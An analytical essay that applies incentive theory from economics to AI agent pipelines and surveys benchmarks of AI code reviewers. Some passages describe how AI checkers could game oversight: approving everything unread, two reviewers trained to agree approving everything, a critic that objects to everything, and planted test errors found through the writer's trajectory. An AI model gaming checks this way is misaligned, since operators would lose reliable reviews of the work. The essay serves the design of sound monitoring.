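The bonus also had a side effect on flights close to 15 minutes late, the point at which the government counted a flight as late. Over the first three years, Continental planes that landed on course to be 15 to 16 minutes late had recorded taxi times to the gate about 13% shorter than planes on course for delays of under 10 minutes. Forbes and colleagues found signs that staff hurried these planes and also misreported some arrival times. They found no such pattern at airlines without a bonus, or at three airlines that later set targets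 their staff had little chance of meeting. A shared reward can give colleagues a reason to press one another for better results, but they may focus on the results that the reward measures.

### What the model would require of an AI agent

For Kandel and Lazear's formula to describe an AI agent, each part of it would need a counterpart:

- The share of output, f(e)/N, requires the agent to have a stake in the result of the whole pipeline. Training that rewarded it for the pipeline's final output might create one. Simply connecting ready-made models would not.
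- The cost of effort, C(e), requires that careful work use up something the agent would otherwise tend to save, and that the agent can vary how much it uses.
- The pressure, P, requires a consequence that the agent tends to avoid and that careful work makes less likely. If pressure depends on how hard the others work, the agent also has to see their work and tend to match it. AI agents do sometimes conform to one another, but as in the four-worker team, conformity could just as well keep standards low.
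- Shame requires the agent to have information that another agent will examine its work. The consequences must also reach the agent that did the work, or at least influence how its model behaves in future.
- Guilt requires a tendency to work carefully even when no check is coming. Training might instil this, and an agent that had it would not need a checker to deter it from careless work.
- Mutual monitoring requires the checker to have a reason to look closely and to report what it finds. An operator can instruct it to do both, without any circle of punishment, but then needs some way of knowing whether the checker follows the instruction.

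## Effort when each worker sees the one before

In Kandel and Lazear's model, someone has to be willing to reproach a shirker. Winter's chain doesn't require this, because the next worker penalizes a shirker just by shirking too. Winter calculated how much this threat could save a principal.

### Winter's example

Each worker has one task, which is certain to succeed if the worker makes an effort and otherwise succeeds with probability α. Effort costs the worker c. The project succeeds only if every task does. The principal learns only whether the project succeeded, so the only way to motivate a worker is to promise a payment if the project succeeds. Suppose α is 1/2 and c is 1.

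If two workers cannot see each other and one of them works, the other gets the promised payment minus the effort cost of 1 by working too, or half the payment on average by shirking. Working is at least as good as shirking if the payment is at least 2, or c/(1 − α) in general. The principal therefore pays 4 in total for effort that costs the workers only 2.

Now suppose the second worker sees whether the first one made an effort, but not whether the first task succeeded. If the first worked, the second faces the same choice as before and must still be promised 2 to work. If the first shirked, the second would net 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 by working and 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 by shirking, so the second shirks too.

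The first worker can foresee this. Shirking would now reduce the chance of success from 1 to 1/4, instead of to 1/2, so a smaller promised payment is enough. The smallest payment v for which v − 1 is at least v/4 is 1.33, or c/(1 − α²) in general. The total payment falls from 4 to 3.33.

At exactly these payments, a worker is indifferent between working and shirking. If the principal adds a tiny amount to each payment, the two workers in sequence will both work, and this is the model's only outcome in which each responds sensibly to what has happened. Two workers who cannot see each other might still both shirk if paid slightly more than 2 each, because a worker who expects the other to shirk has no reason to work.

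With three workers in a chain, shirking by the first would lead the other two to shirk as well, reducing the chance of success to 1/8. The first worker therefore needs a reward of only 1.14, the second 1.33 and the third 2. The total is 4.48, compared with 6 if no worker could see another's effort.

In longer chains, the principal has to pay the early workers little more than the cost of their effort. For ten workers whose effort costs them 10 in total, the principal would pay 11.6 if each sees the one before and 20 if none sees any other. The last worker must always get 2, because nobody comes afterwards to respond.

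### Which lines of sight matter

Winter's general formula for a worker's payment is

c / (P₁ − P₂)

where P₁ is the chance of success if everyone works, and P₂ is the chance if this worker shirks and so does everyone who would follow suit. The more damage a worker's shirking would set off, the less the principal has to promise that worker. Letting one more worker see a colleague can only add to the number who would follow suit, so in this model greater visibility never costs the principal more.

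Letting workers see more of those before them doesn't always save money, though. In a chain of three, the third worker sees only the second. But if the first shirks, the second shirks, and then the third does too. Showing the third worker the first's effort directly would add nobody to the group that responds, so a chain in which each worker sees only the one before costs no more than a team in which everyone sees all the earlier workers.

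The formula gives these payments for three workers when α is 1/2 and c is 1:

| Who sees whom | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Second and third each see only the first | 1.14 | 2 | 2 | 5.14 |
| Third sees the first and the second | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Each sees the one before (a chain) | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.48 |
| Each sees everyone before | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2 | 4.48 |

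The middle three arrangements all have two lines of sight, and the chain is the least expensive of them. Factory's Missions pipeline, where the reviewer and the tester both check the writer, looks more like the second row, which would be the most expensive of the three if the agents were Winter's workers. However, the formula covers only deterrence, and having two agents check the same code separately may be a good way to find bugs.

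Visibility also helps when it is uncertain. Suppose the second of two workers sees the first with probability q, and the first must choose without knowing whether this will happen. The first worker then needs a payment of 4/(2 + q), which is 2 if the second worker never sees the first, 1.6 if it happens half the time, and 1.33 if it always happens. An even chance of being seen therefore brings 60% of the saving that certainty would. Winter proves that in a team of any size, any increase in the chance of being seen reduces the principal's cost.

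The order of the workers also matters, because those near the end of a chain have fewer people watching them. *Optimal Incentives for Sequential Production* (Winter, 2024), a set of lecture slides on an earlier paper, shows that the workers with the lowest cost of effort should go last. Suppose effort costs one worker 1 and another 2. If the worker with the lower cost goes last, the first worker is paid 2.67 and the last is paid 2, for a total of 4.67. In the opposite order, the payments are 1.33 and 4, for a total of 5.33.

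For a similar reason, the task that most needs effort should go last. If one task succeeds half the time without effort and another only a quarter of the time, the worker on the second is less tempted to shirk. Putting the second task last reduces the total from 3.14 to 2.48. The end of the chain is also an obvious place for the principal to consider adding its own check.

### When the threat to shirk is empty

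The saving depends on the second worker wanting to shirk after seeing the first one shirk. This is true in Winter's example because a worker's effort adds 1/2 to the chance of success if the other has worked, but only 1/4 if the other has shirked.

Tasks like these are complementary: each worker's effort adds more to the chance of success the more the others work. To define this exactly, let p(S) be the chance of success when the workers in group S make an effort and everyone else shirks. Let T be a smaller group contained in S, and let i be a worker outside S. Tasks are complementary if, for every such choice of S, T and i,

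p(S and i) − p(S) > p(T and i) − p(T).

Under substitution, a worker's effort adds the same or less when more of the others work.

Winter's lecture slides give an example of substitution with three workers. The project has no chance of success if nobody works, a 1/3 chance if one does, 1/2 if two do and 7/12 if all three do. When the first two have worked, the third worker's effort adds only 1/12, so if effort costs 1, the third needs a payment of 12.

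But suppose the third worker, with a promise of 12, sees that the other two have shirked. Working alone would give the project a 1/3 chance and the worker 12/3 − 1 = 3 on average, while shirking would bring nothing. The third worker would therefore work rather than copy the others. The others know this, so they don't worry that shirking will lead to more of it. All three need a promise of 12 to work, whether or not they can see one another.

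Winter's first results allow empty threats. They require only a Nash equilibrium, as in Holmstrom's bonus scheme, and in such an equilibrium a worker can threaten to shirk if they see shirking. If everyone works, nobody has to carry out the threat, so it does not matter whether they would want to. A chain in the 7/12 example would then need payments of only 1.71, 4 and 12, a total of 17.7 instead of 36.

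Winter then applies a stricter test, which rules out a plan if another plan never does worse and sometimes does better. The whole saving survives this test when tasks are complements but disappears when they are substitutes. *Transparency and incentives among peers* (Winter 2010), the published version, accordingly presents the saving as a result about complementary tasks.

Whether the stages of an agent pipeline are complements or substitutes depends on what the agents do. Designing a database and writing the program that uses it are complements if the product is useless without both. Writing and checking may be substitutes, because a checker can make up for a careless writer.

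In a hypothetical example, a careful writer leaves an error in 20% of features and a careless one in 60%. A careful checker misses 30% of errors and a careless one 90%, and every error the checker finds is fixed. Careful checking then raises the share of error-free features by 12 percentage points (from 82% to 94%) if the writer was careful, and by 36 points (from 46% to 82%) if the writer was careless.

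A checker who cares about the result should therefore look harder after seeing signs of sloppy work. An operator would want that, but it is the opposite of the response that motivates Winter's first worker to make an effort. A writer who wanted to save effort could count on the checker to make up for it. So although this model is the closest to a pipeline in its layout, it supports deterrence least when the second stage exists to repair the first stage's work.

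### Which workers to put together

Winter also used the distinction to ask who should share a room when teams have to stay small. Suppose nine people are making turkey sandwiches, with three cutting bread, three spreading mayonnaise and three slicing turkey. A function-based team would put the three bread cutters together, while a process-based team would have one person from each stage. Cutting bread and slicing turkey are complementary because a sandwich needs both. Two people cutting bread for different sandwiches are more like substitutes.

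Winter's proof covers a simpler case with four workers and two products, each made in two stages. A product succeeds if both its stages do, and the project succeeds if at least one product does. In each pair of workers, one sees the other's effort before acting.

Suppose a stage succeeds 80% of the time with effort and 40% of the time without it, and that effort costs 1. If the principal pairs workers who do the same stage of different products, each of the four needs a payment of 8.68, the same as if they saw nothing. If it pairs workers on the same product, the two whose effort is visible need only 5.79 each, and the total payment falls from 34.7 to 28.9.

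Winter cites two findings that fit this account. Teasley and colleagues found that software teams in shared "war rooms" were twice as productive as similar teams in closed offices. Sharing a room also makes asking questions easier, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from seeing one another's effort. Gould and Winter's study of professional baseball players comes closer to testing complementarity. Players tried harder when teammates in complementary roles did, but teammates in substitutable roles had a negative effect on one another.

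### A chain with no principal

In Winter's model the principal pays the workers and keeps whatever is left. A partnership pays out everything it produces, so Holmstrom's proof applies to it unless its members can see something of one another's effort, as they can when they act in sequence. *Efficiency in Hierarchies*, an earlier paper than Winter's, showed that a principal with two agents could get efficient effort from both if the second acted after seeing what the first did. Strausz proved that a partnership could get the same result without a principal.

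A hypothetical rule for splitting output between two partners shows how this is possible. Output is the sum of their efforts, and an effort of e costs e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1 each, for an output of 2. If output reaches 2, the second partner gets 0.5 and the first gets the rest. If output is below 2, the first partner gets all of it.

Suppose the first partner puts in an effort of 1. The second can then bring output up to 2 at a cost of 0.5 and just break even. If the first partner does any less, making up the difference would cost the second more than 0.5, so the second gives up. The first partner then keeps only what they produced alone, which is worth less than 0.5 after the cost of effort. An effort of 1 brings the first partner 1.5 at a cost of 0.5, a net 1, so they choose it.

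The same rule fails if the second partner cannot see the first. If the second will work at 1 regardless, the first can cut effort to 0.9, lower output to 1.9 and collect all of it. The first partner then keeps about 1.5 after the cost of effort, instead of 1.

In this example, the partners' efforts add together, so the work itself has no complementarity. The threshold in the sharing rule creates complementarity because the second partner's effort earns nothing unless the first has done enough. Winter's principal cannot use such a threshold because the only results are success and failure.

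The invented split is very uneven because the second partner only breaks even. If the first partner paid the second a fixed sum whatever happened, both could gain and their incentives would not change.

Strausz's theorem applies to partnerships with many more than two members. Under his rule, efficient production is the only equilibrium outcome. Partners don't have to report on each other or risk unlimited losses, and the rule still works when they have only imperfect information about earlier effort. It also withstands attempts to sabotage production or renegotiate the shares later.

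### One partner's report

In Miller's partnership, the partners don't have to respond to one another's effort, because the sharing rule relies on one partner's report about another.

The four workers, A, B, C and D, illustrate the rule. Each produces 1 at full effort, at a cost of 0.5. Suppose that A sees B but nobody sees C or D. A has to report on B before anyone knows the total output. If the total reaches 4, everyone gets roughly a quarter of it. If it falls short, A gets 1% of it after giving B a good report, or a fixed 0.04 after a bad one.

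Suppose B cuts back to 0.9. A expects an output of 3.9, and 1% of that is 0.039, so A does slightly better by reporting B and taking the 0.04. B gets nothing, and C and D share the rest.

If C cuts back instead, A still sees B work, so A expects an output of 4 and gives B a good report. The total is then 3.9, so under the rule C and D get nothing and B gets almost all of it. A also loses nearly everything by shirking. Each of the four therefore does best by working when the others do, and the payments always add up to exactly what the team produces.

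The scheme generally fails with only two partners, because any money taken from B would have to go to A, who could then slack and blame B. With a third partner, the money can go to someone who had no part in the report.

Miller points out that side payments can defeat the scheme. In the example, B could cut back slightly and bribe A to give a good report. Under the rule, C and D would then take the blame, and A and B would collect 3.9 between them instead of 2.

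A also has very little reason to find out what B did. Miller assumes A sees it automatically. If looking took any effort, A would do better to skip it and give B a good report every time, as long as A expected B to work. But once B realised A was not looking, B would have no reason to work.

### Cashiers in and out of view

Mas and Moretti's supermarket study offers some of the best evidence that people respond to being seen at work. It covered 394 cashiers in six stores, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Speedy Spillovers* (2009). In Mas and Moretti's 2006 draft, when the usual productivity of a cashier's colleagues rose by 10%, that cashier's effort rose by 1.7%.

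Mas and Moretti found no sign that managers brought in fast cashiers just before a rush, when everyone would have sped up anyway. Fast cashiers did not tend to arrive just before the number of customers rose, and the colleagues who would be present ten minutes later had no effect on a cashier's current speed.

Most of the gain came from cashiers who were slower than average, and fast cashiers did not slow down much when they worked with slow ones. Mas and Moretti calculated that the best mix of fast and slow cashiers on each shift could save the chain about 124,000 hours of work a year. But the cashiers chose their own shifts and might have wanted higher pay to give up that choice.

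The cashiers' response to being seen fits the previous section's account of shame better than it fits Winter's theory. Cashiers' efforts are closer to substitutes than complements, since a fast cashier leaves fewer customers for the others, so a cashier in view had little reason to fear that slowing down would make colleagues give up. The cashiers also worked side by side, not in a chain.

### A chain in the laboratory

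In *See No Evil* (2011; published in a journal in 2014), Steiger and Zultan tested an actual chain, with students in groups of four over twelve rounds. In each round, the members took turns deciding whether to contribute to a joint project, and their order changed between rounds. Members of some groups saw none of the earlier decisions, some saw only the one immediately before theirs, and some saw them all.

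Half of the groups had a project with complementarity, in which the first contribution raised output by 10 units and the fourth by 190. In the other half, every contribution raised output by 80 units. In both cases, output was 180 units if no one contributed and 500 if all four members did. Each unit was worth 4 points to each of the first two members and 5 points to each of the last two, and contributing cost a member 650 points.

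With complementarity, the fourth contribution was worth at least 760 points to the person making it, so members gained by completing a full set. When every contribution added 80 units, contributing earned a member at most 400 points, so a member who cared only about their own points would not contribute, whatever the others had done.

The share of members who contributed was as follows:

| | No sight | Chain | Full sight |
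|---|---|---|---|
| Complementarity, rounds 1–6 | 62% | 69% | 57% |
| Complementarity, rounds 7–12 | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Equal additions, rounds 1–6 | 54% | 62% | 52% |
| Equal additions, rounds 7–12 | 47% | 55% | 42% |

With complementarity, the results came to match Winter's theory fairly well. By the second half, the chain was doing as well as full sight and much better than no sight. With 16 groups in each condition, the chain's advantage over no sight was statistically significant at the 5% level, while full sight's advantage was significant only at the 10% level. Members near the end of the chain also tended to infer from a neighbour's contribution that the earlier members had contributed, as the argument about indirect sight requires.

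The players needed time to learn this. In the first round, contributions were significantly lower when players could see all earlier decisions than when they could see none. After that, in groups where only some members contributed, the free riders tended to start contributing if members could see earlier decisions, and the contributors tended to stop if they could not.

When each contribution added the same amount, visibility did not significantly change the overall contribution rate, but it did change who contributed. Early members contributed more when others could see them, probably to encourage the rest. Late members contributed less when they could see everyone before them than when they saw only the previous member, because they were more likely to see that someone had already failed to contribute.

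Winter's formula leaves out this drawback of visibility. In his equilibrium nobody shirks, so nobody sees a bad example. In real teams some people shirk anyway, and if workers can see everyone before them, all those after a shirker see the bad example. If each worker sees only the one before, a worker who contributes despite a predecessor's shirking can keep the next worker from seeing it. AI pipelines would carry a similar risk if agents tended to imitate poor work they saw.

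Players in the experiment were more likely to contribute after seeing others do so, even when each contribution added the same amount and they had no financial reason to reciprocate. The effect was much stronger when complementarity gave them such a reason. An AI agent without a stake in the project would need some habit of reciprocating to show even the weaker effect.

### When looking is a choice

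Steiger and Zultan's players saw earlier decisions automatically, whereas Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, let some players decide whether to look. Their 176 participants played in pairs for 15 rounds. Each player earned £8 if both made a high effort and £2 if neither did. If only one did, that player got nothing and the other got £10. One round, chosen at random, counted for payment.

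The second player in each pair could look at the first player's choice before making their own. Looking was free, and second players did it about 80% of the time. In some pairs, the first player learned at the end of each round whether the second had looked, while in others they never found out. In a third set of pairs, included for comparison, a computer decided whether the second player would see the choice.

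Across all pairs, players chose high effort 72% of the time when the first player learned about the looking and 58% when the first player did not. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive (p = 0.056), and the difference was not statistically significant among pairs whose second player chose whether to look.

The researchers had thought first players might resent being watched and work less, but they found little sign of this. They think looking helped because it suggested that the second player was more likely to work hard if the first player did, since someone who intends to shirk regardless has no reason to look.

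## What makes a checker check carefully

Winter's second worker sees the first one's effort automatically, and the players in the experiment by Drouvelis and colleagues could look for free. But most checking takes effort, because somebody has to read the code or count the money. A checker who skips this can still hand in a report, and the approval may look exactly like one given after an hour's reading. Kandel and Lazear's circle of punishment doesn't help if nobody can tell who did the checking.

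### Planted errors

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010 working paper; article published in 2012) describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who is too busy to count the till and hires Bob to compare it with each night's bills. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting, and if she pays it for reporting no mismatch, he will always report that. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

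In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

In the formal version, the principal usually asks a worker to work but occasionally, in secret, asks the worker to shirk. The monitor earns a payment for correctly reporting which happened. Without the occasional shirking, the monitor could report good work every time without looking, as A could in Miller's partnership.

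Suppose a principal hires someone to review files and secretly plants an error in one file in ten. The other nine are clean. Reading a file takes the reviewer one unit of effort and always shows whether it contains an error.

If the principal pays the same bonus for every correct verdict, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 90% of the time. Reading raises that to 100%, which is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least 10. Rahman's contract instead pays 1.11 for approving a clean file and 10 for catching a planted error. The reviewer's averages per file are then as follows:

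| | Payment | Effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Approve it unread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reject it unread | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Raising both payments slightly makes reading the best choice, so careful review costs the principal just over 2 per file instead of 10. In general, if a share μ of the files is clean and reading costs c, the two payments are c/μ and c/(1 − μ). The average payment per file stays at 2c however rarely the principal plants an error, but the reward for catching one grows, reaching 100c when one file in a hundred has a planted error. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may be capped, which would limit how rare the tests could be.

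Many organisations already run tests like these. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality in among the tasks.

The scheme fails if the worker tells the monitor about the test. This could easily happen in a pipeline like Missions, where the reviewer reads the writer's trajectory and might find any instruction from the operator to plant an error. The operator would do better to insert the error after the writer has finished, and would have to remove it before release.

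Ann doesn't have to catch every departure from her instructions. If Bob finds a quicker way of counting that detects every mismatch, his reports will be the same as before and she loses nothing. Rahman's general theorem uses this idea to avoid needing an endless series of monitors watching monitors, because a monitor who takes a shortcut that no test could detect is still monitoring effectively.

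### Assigning checks that nobody makes

In Rahman's model, the principal pays for real checks. Marx and Squintani (2009), in *Individual accountability in teams*, found a way to get workers to make an effort without such checks. In their model, output is high only if both of two workers make an effort. Each can also monitor the other, at a cost. Monitoring produces proof if the other worker shirked, but it can't prove that they worked. The principal sees only the output and, as under many union contracts, may penalise a worker only by showing that that worker failed to do their job.

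If the workers' only duty is to work, low output doesn't show which of them shirked. The principal therefore adds a duty to monitor. Suppose A shirks and B works. Output is low, and A can't prove that B shirked, because B didn't. A must have either shirked or failed to expose a shirker. Either one breaches A's duties, so the principal can penalise A without knowing which A did.

Both workers therefore make an effort, and neither monitors. The principal overlooks the lack of monitoring as long as output is high. A principal who did the monitoring personally would actually have to do it some of the time, because otherwise the workers would not make an effort.

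The argument holds only if low output always means that someone shirked. If a project can also fail because the task was too hard, this rule would penalise workers who had both worked and monitored.

Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, use a bonus instead of a penalty. A worker earns it by exposing a shirker, but only if the project still succeeds. Without the bonus, Winter's two workers, who can't see each other and whose tasks succeed half the time without effort, might both shirk even at a wage of 2.1 each. With a bonus of 10, and monitoring that costs 0.1 and always catches a shirker, a worker who expects the other to shirk nets about 0.5 by shirking too, but 4.95 by working and monitoring.

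Shirking no longer makes sense for either worker. When both work, there is no shirking to report, so the principal never pays the bonus. Without the bonus, the principal could rule out shirking only by raising one worker's wage above 4, for a total of just over 6 instead of just over 4.

These two schemes work entirely by deterrence, which suits an employer who would consider monitoring a waste once everyone is working. A pipeline's operator also needs the checks to happen, because the writers leave errors even when told to be careful, and those errors have to be corrected.

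### Reviewers with work of their own

Deb, Li and Mukherjee (2016), in *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations*, give a reason to separate producing from evaluating. They study a firm that bases pay partly on what workers privately report about their colleagues. If the evaluators do no production work, like supervisors, the firm can get fully efficient effort even from a one-off contract. If each worker both produces and evaluates, the firm can't motivate effort and honest reporting separately, and the best one-off contract is inefficient. The best contract may even ignore some informative signals of effort.

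Suppose two workers evaluate each other and the one with the better evaluation gets a bonus of 10. An honest worker who praises a hard-working colleague could then lose the 10. A supervisor on a fixed salary has no such reason to lie. But a fixed salary gave Bob no reason to count the till, so separating evaluation from the work solves only part of the problem when evaluation takes effort.

### Starting from what the principal can verify

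Sometimes only people doing related work know enough to evaluate a team member's work. Engineers on connected parts of a system, for example, may understand one another's code better than any outsider does. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026) work out how a principal should arrange the checking in such a team.

In the model, tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, and each has a hidden answer, A or B, such as whether a component is sound or faulty. A worker who exerts effort at cost c learns the answer to their own task and reports it. A worker who shirks may report anything. The principal knows only the answer at 0, which represents the principal's own expertise.

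Random shocks occur along the line at rate λ, and each one redraws the answer by the toss of a coin. Two tasks a distance d apart therefore have the same answer with probability

½ + ½e^(−λd).

Nearby tasks usually have the same answer, so the principal can reward a worker for agreeing with a neighbour. If the neighbour is working, a worker who also works agrees with the probability above, while a shirker agrees half the time. Effort raises the chance of a bonus by ½e^(−λd), so to make it worthwhile the bonus has to be at least

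2c × e^(λd).

Suppose there are two workers, a near one who is one step from the principal and a far one who is two steps away. Effort costs 1, and answers one step apart agree 90% of the time. If the compared answers are one step apart, the bonus for agreement is 2.5 and costs the principal 2.25 on average. Answers two steps apart agree only 82% of the time, so the bonus rises to 3.13 and its average cost to 2.56. Comparing the far worker with the near one is therefore cheaper than comparing the far worker with the principal.

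The formulas give these average costs for four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Near worker | Far worker | Total | Can both shirk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal checks both | 2.25 | 2.56 | 4.81 | No |
| Principal checks far worker, then both check near worker | 2.03 | 2.56 | 4.59 | No |
| Principal checks near worker, who checks far worker (a chain) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 | No |
| Principal checks near worker, and the workers check each other | 2.03 | 2.25 | 4.28 | Yes |

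The last arrangement is circular. The near worker earns a bonus of 2.5 only by agreeing with both the principal and the far worker, and the far worker earns 2.5 by agreeing with the near worker. This arrangement is the cheapest because it uses more information about the near worker.

But if the near worker shirks and guesses at random, the far worker will agree half the time with or without effort, and so shirks too. If the far worker is guessing, effort raises the near worker's chance of a bonus only from 25% to 45%. That increase is worth 0.5, less than the effort costs. The team can therefore settle into an outcome where nobody works.

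In the chain, the near worker's pay depends only on agreement with the principal, so the near worker does best to work whatever the far worker does. The far worker can infer this, so it expects an honest report from the near worker and does best to work too. If both workers are rational and each knows the other is, this is the only possible outcome.

Ichihashi and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract with this guarantee never gives a worker authority over the pay of anyone closer to the principal. Workers near the start must want to work even if everyone further along shirks and reports something arbitrary. The principal can therefore fix their pay at the lowest amount that any of those later reports would have produced, and they will still want to work. Their pay then no longer depends on the later reports.

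The best structure is a chain because the cost of a comparison rises faster and faster with distance, so several short links cost less than one long one. But this rising cost gives the principal a reason to keep the workers' tasks close together. In an example with four workers, the principal would learn most by placing them 0.22 apart on the line, but the cost of incentives reduces the best spacing to about 0.16. The furthest worker is then at 0.63 instead of 0.89, so the team learns less about the most unfamiliar tasks.

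Secrecy can reduce this distortion. The principal usually gives two workers widely separated tasks but occasionally gives both the same one, without telling either. Suppose they get the same task 2% of the time, and in half of those cases it is the task a given worker would normally do. A bonus of 200 for agreeing with a colleague on that task costs the principal 2 on average and gives the worker a reason to make an effort every time. As with planted errors, rare tests need very large rewards, and the tests fail if workers can find out when one is happening.

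The operator of a pipeline might start with a reliable test suite and compare a reviewer's verdicts with the test results. This would show whether the reviewer was dependable on faults that the tests cover. The operator could then rely on the reviewer, more cautiously, for similar faults that the tests don't cover. The tests would have authority over the reviewer, and the reviewer over the writer, even though the writer acts first.

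Rewarding agreement is risky without such a starting point. If an operator trained two AI reviewers only to agree with each other, they could earn a perfect score by approving everything. They could also agree and both be wrong if they missed the same errors.

### Tests with planted and real bugs

Planted errors can measure an AI reviewer's miss rate, though they can't motivate it through its pay. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six models from different companies on short Python and Java programs, some correct and others with a planted bug. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When also asked to explain and fix any problem, they accepted 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones.

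If 10 of 100 programs had bugs, either prompt would catch nearly every bug. The longer prompt would produce about five false alarms instead of three, but also about nine fixes that passed the tests. In this experiment, asking the reviewer to do more made it more useful, but hardly any better at finding bugs.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had found a much higher rate of false alarms. Under the longer prompt, their models rejected an average of 60.7% of programs labelled correct, compared with 20.3% for Farrag's newer models under the same scoring. Many of the programs that Farrag's models rejected were faulty. For one of the three sets of problems, the published checking code defined the tests but never ran them. Farrag also found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels. Rahman's contract depends on the principal knowing the right answer,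 so with an answer key like this one, it would penalise reviewers for being careful.

Real bugs are harder to find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes to open-source software in which people had later confirmed a bug. AI reviewers examined each change without being told it contained a bug. The reviewers ranked their findings by severity, and the researchers counted the bug as caught if it was among the top five.

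The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the change was merged and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Some of the remaining misses may not have been reviewer errors. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of 40 bugs and judged that three either were not real defects or could not have been detected from the information available.

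Even allowing for that, the best reviewer missed about a fifth of the real bugs, while Farrag's reviewers missed about 1% of the planted ones. Farrag's programs were also short and came with a written statement of what they should do. An operator who tested a reviewer only on small, self-contained bugs could therefore greatly underestimate how many real ones it misses.

### Carelessness and inability

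A checker can miss an error because it didn't look hard enough or because it couldn't recognise the error however hard it looked. The economic models are about the first problem. Ann can get Bob to count the till by offering him a bonus, but only because he knows how to count.

One way to distinguish the two is to have the same checker look again with more time or better instructions. Yang and colleagues found that higher reasoning settings, which let a model think more before it answers, could raise the share of bugs caught from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. About a third of the misses at the lower setting were therefore avoidable, since the same model could find those bugs.

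Prompts that encouraged reviewers to explore the code further improved results by up to 5.8% and raised costs by 10%. Using several agents improved results by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

Such prompts might help because the reviewers, according to their logs, spent most of their time reading and searching and seldom ran code. The one based on Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and the one based on GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews were over by turn 17, compared with turn 35 for Claude Opus 5. A pipeline operator has an advantage over Ann, because an employer can rarely watch a human reviewer this closely. But a long review isn't necessarily careful, and a reviewer may finish quickly because the bug was easy to find.

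Other failures look more like inability, such as misjudging how an outside library behaves. Sometimes the reviewer lacks information. On code from large private company repositories, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there were impossible to infer from the change alone. In such cases, more effort helps only if the reviewer can look up the missing facts. Otherwise, the operator has to supply them.

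Some misses are hard to classify. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading code comment or description of the change. They might have found the bug by testing the claim, but it isn't clear whether they didn't put in the effort or didn't recognise that the claim needed testing.

Training could make careful checking a habit, and planted bugs make rewards easy to assign because the trainer knows the right answer. But rewarding the model only for catching bugs would repeat the mistake of paying Bob for every mismatch he reports, and the model could learn to object to everything. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critic models at OpenAI using bugs that people had deliberately inserted, and found that longer critiques could also contain more invented problems. A trainer would need to include clean programs and reward the model for approving them.

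### When there is no answer key

Code is relatively easy to check because someone can run it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, where the best available standard is the opinion of experienced researchers. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model had to say which one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

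The researchers also had trouble agreeing at first, with an estimated agreement of 53% when they scored proposals alone. This rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which is closer to carelessness. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a clear gap between the two proposals' scores.

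With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5, which caught the most bugs in the open-source code, and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored close to 50%. Skill at reviewing code doesn't seem to carry over to this task, though the test is too small to be sure.

These scores don't prove that the models lack the ability. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Fable 5 had done very little reasoning in *TASTE* and couldn't search the web. The commenter also estimated that the human researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so their judgements might have changed with more time too.

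## Whether a model's output is like a worker's effort

It is hard to say whether Claude Fable 5's score on *TASTE* reflects carelessness or inability, partly because it isn't clear what would count as effort in an AI model.

In the economic models, effort is a burden to the worker, the worker chooses how much to make, and the principal can't see that choice. The theory needs all three conditions. If effort were no burden, the worker would have no reason to hold back. If the worker had no choice, a bonus couldn't change how much effort they made. If the principal could see effort, the principal would simply pay for it.

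Two other kinds of failure can look like low effort from outside. A worker may lack the skill for a task without the principal knowing, as in Varian's last model, or a capable worker may make a mistake. Incentives can help with hidden effort, but a lack of skill calls for choosing a different worker, and a mistake calls for fixing the work.

Effort is a burden to a worker, and this is the feature of effort that is hardest to find in an AI agent. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the operator pays for them. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning doesn't tire the agent. But if training rewarded short answers, the model could learn to use fewer tokens. It would then behave as if it preferred to avoid effort, which is all that the economic models assume about a worker's attitude to effort.

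### Five hard cases

| Case | Does it save the agent anything? | Does the agent choose it? | Is it hidden from the operator? | Kind of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sets a low reasoning budget | No | Only within the limit | No | Plain error, at a rate the operator accepted | A larger budget, or repair |
| A random sample turns out badly | No | No | Often | Plain error | Another attempt, or repair |
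| The task is beyond the model | No | No | Often | Hidden ability | Selection |
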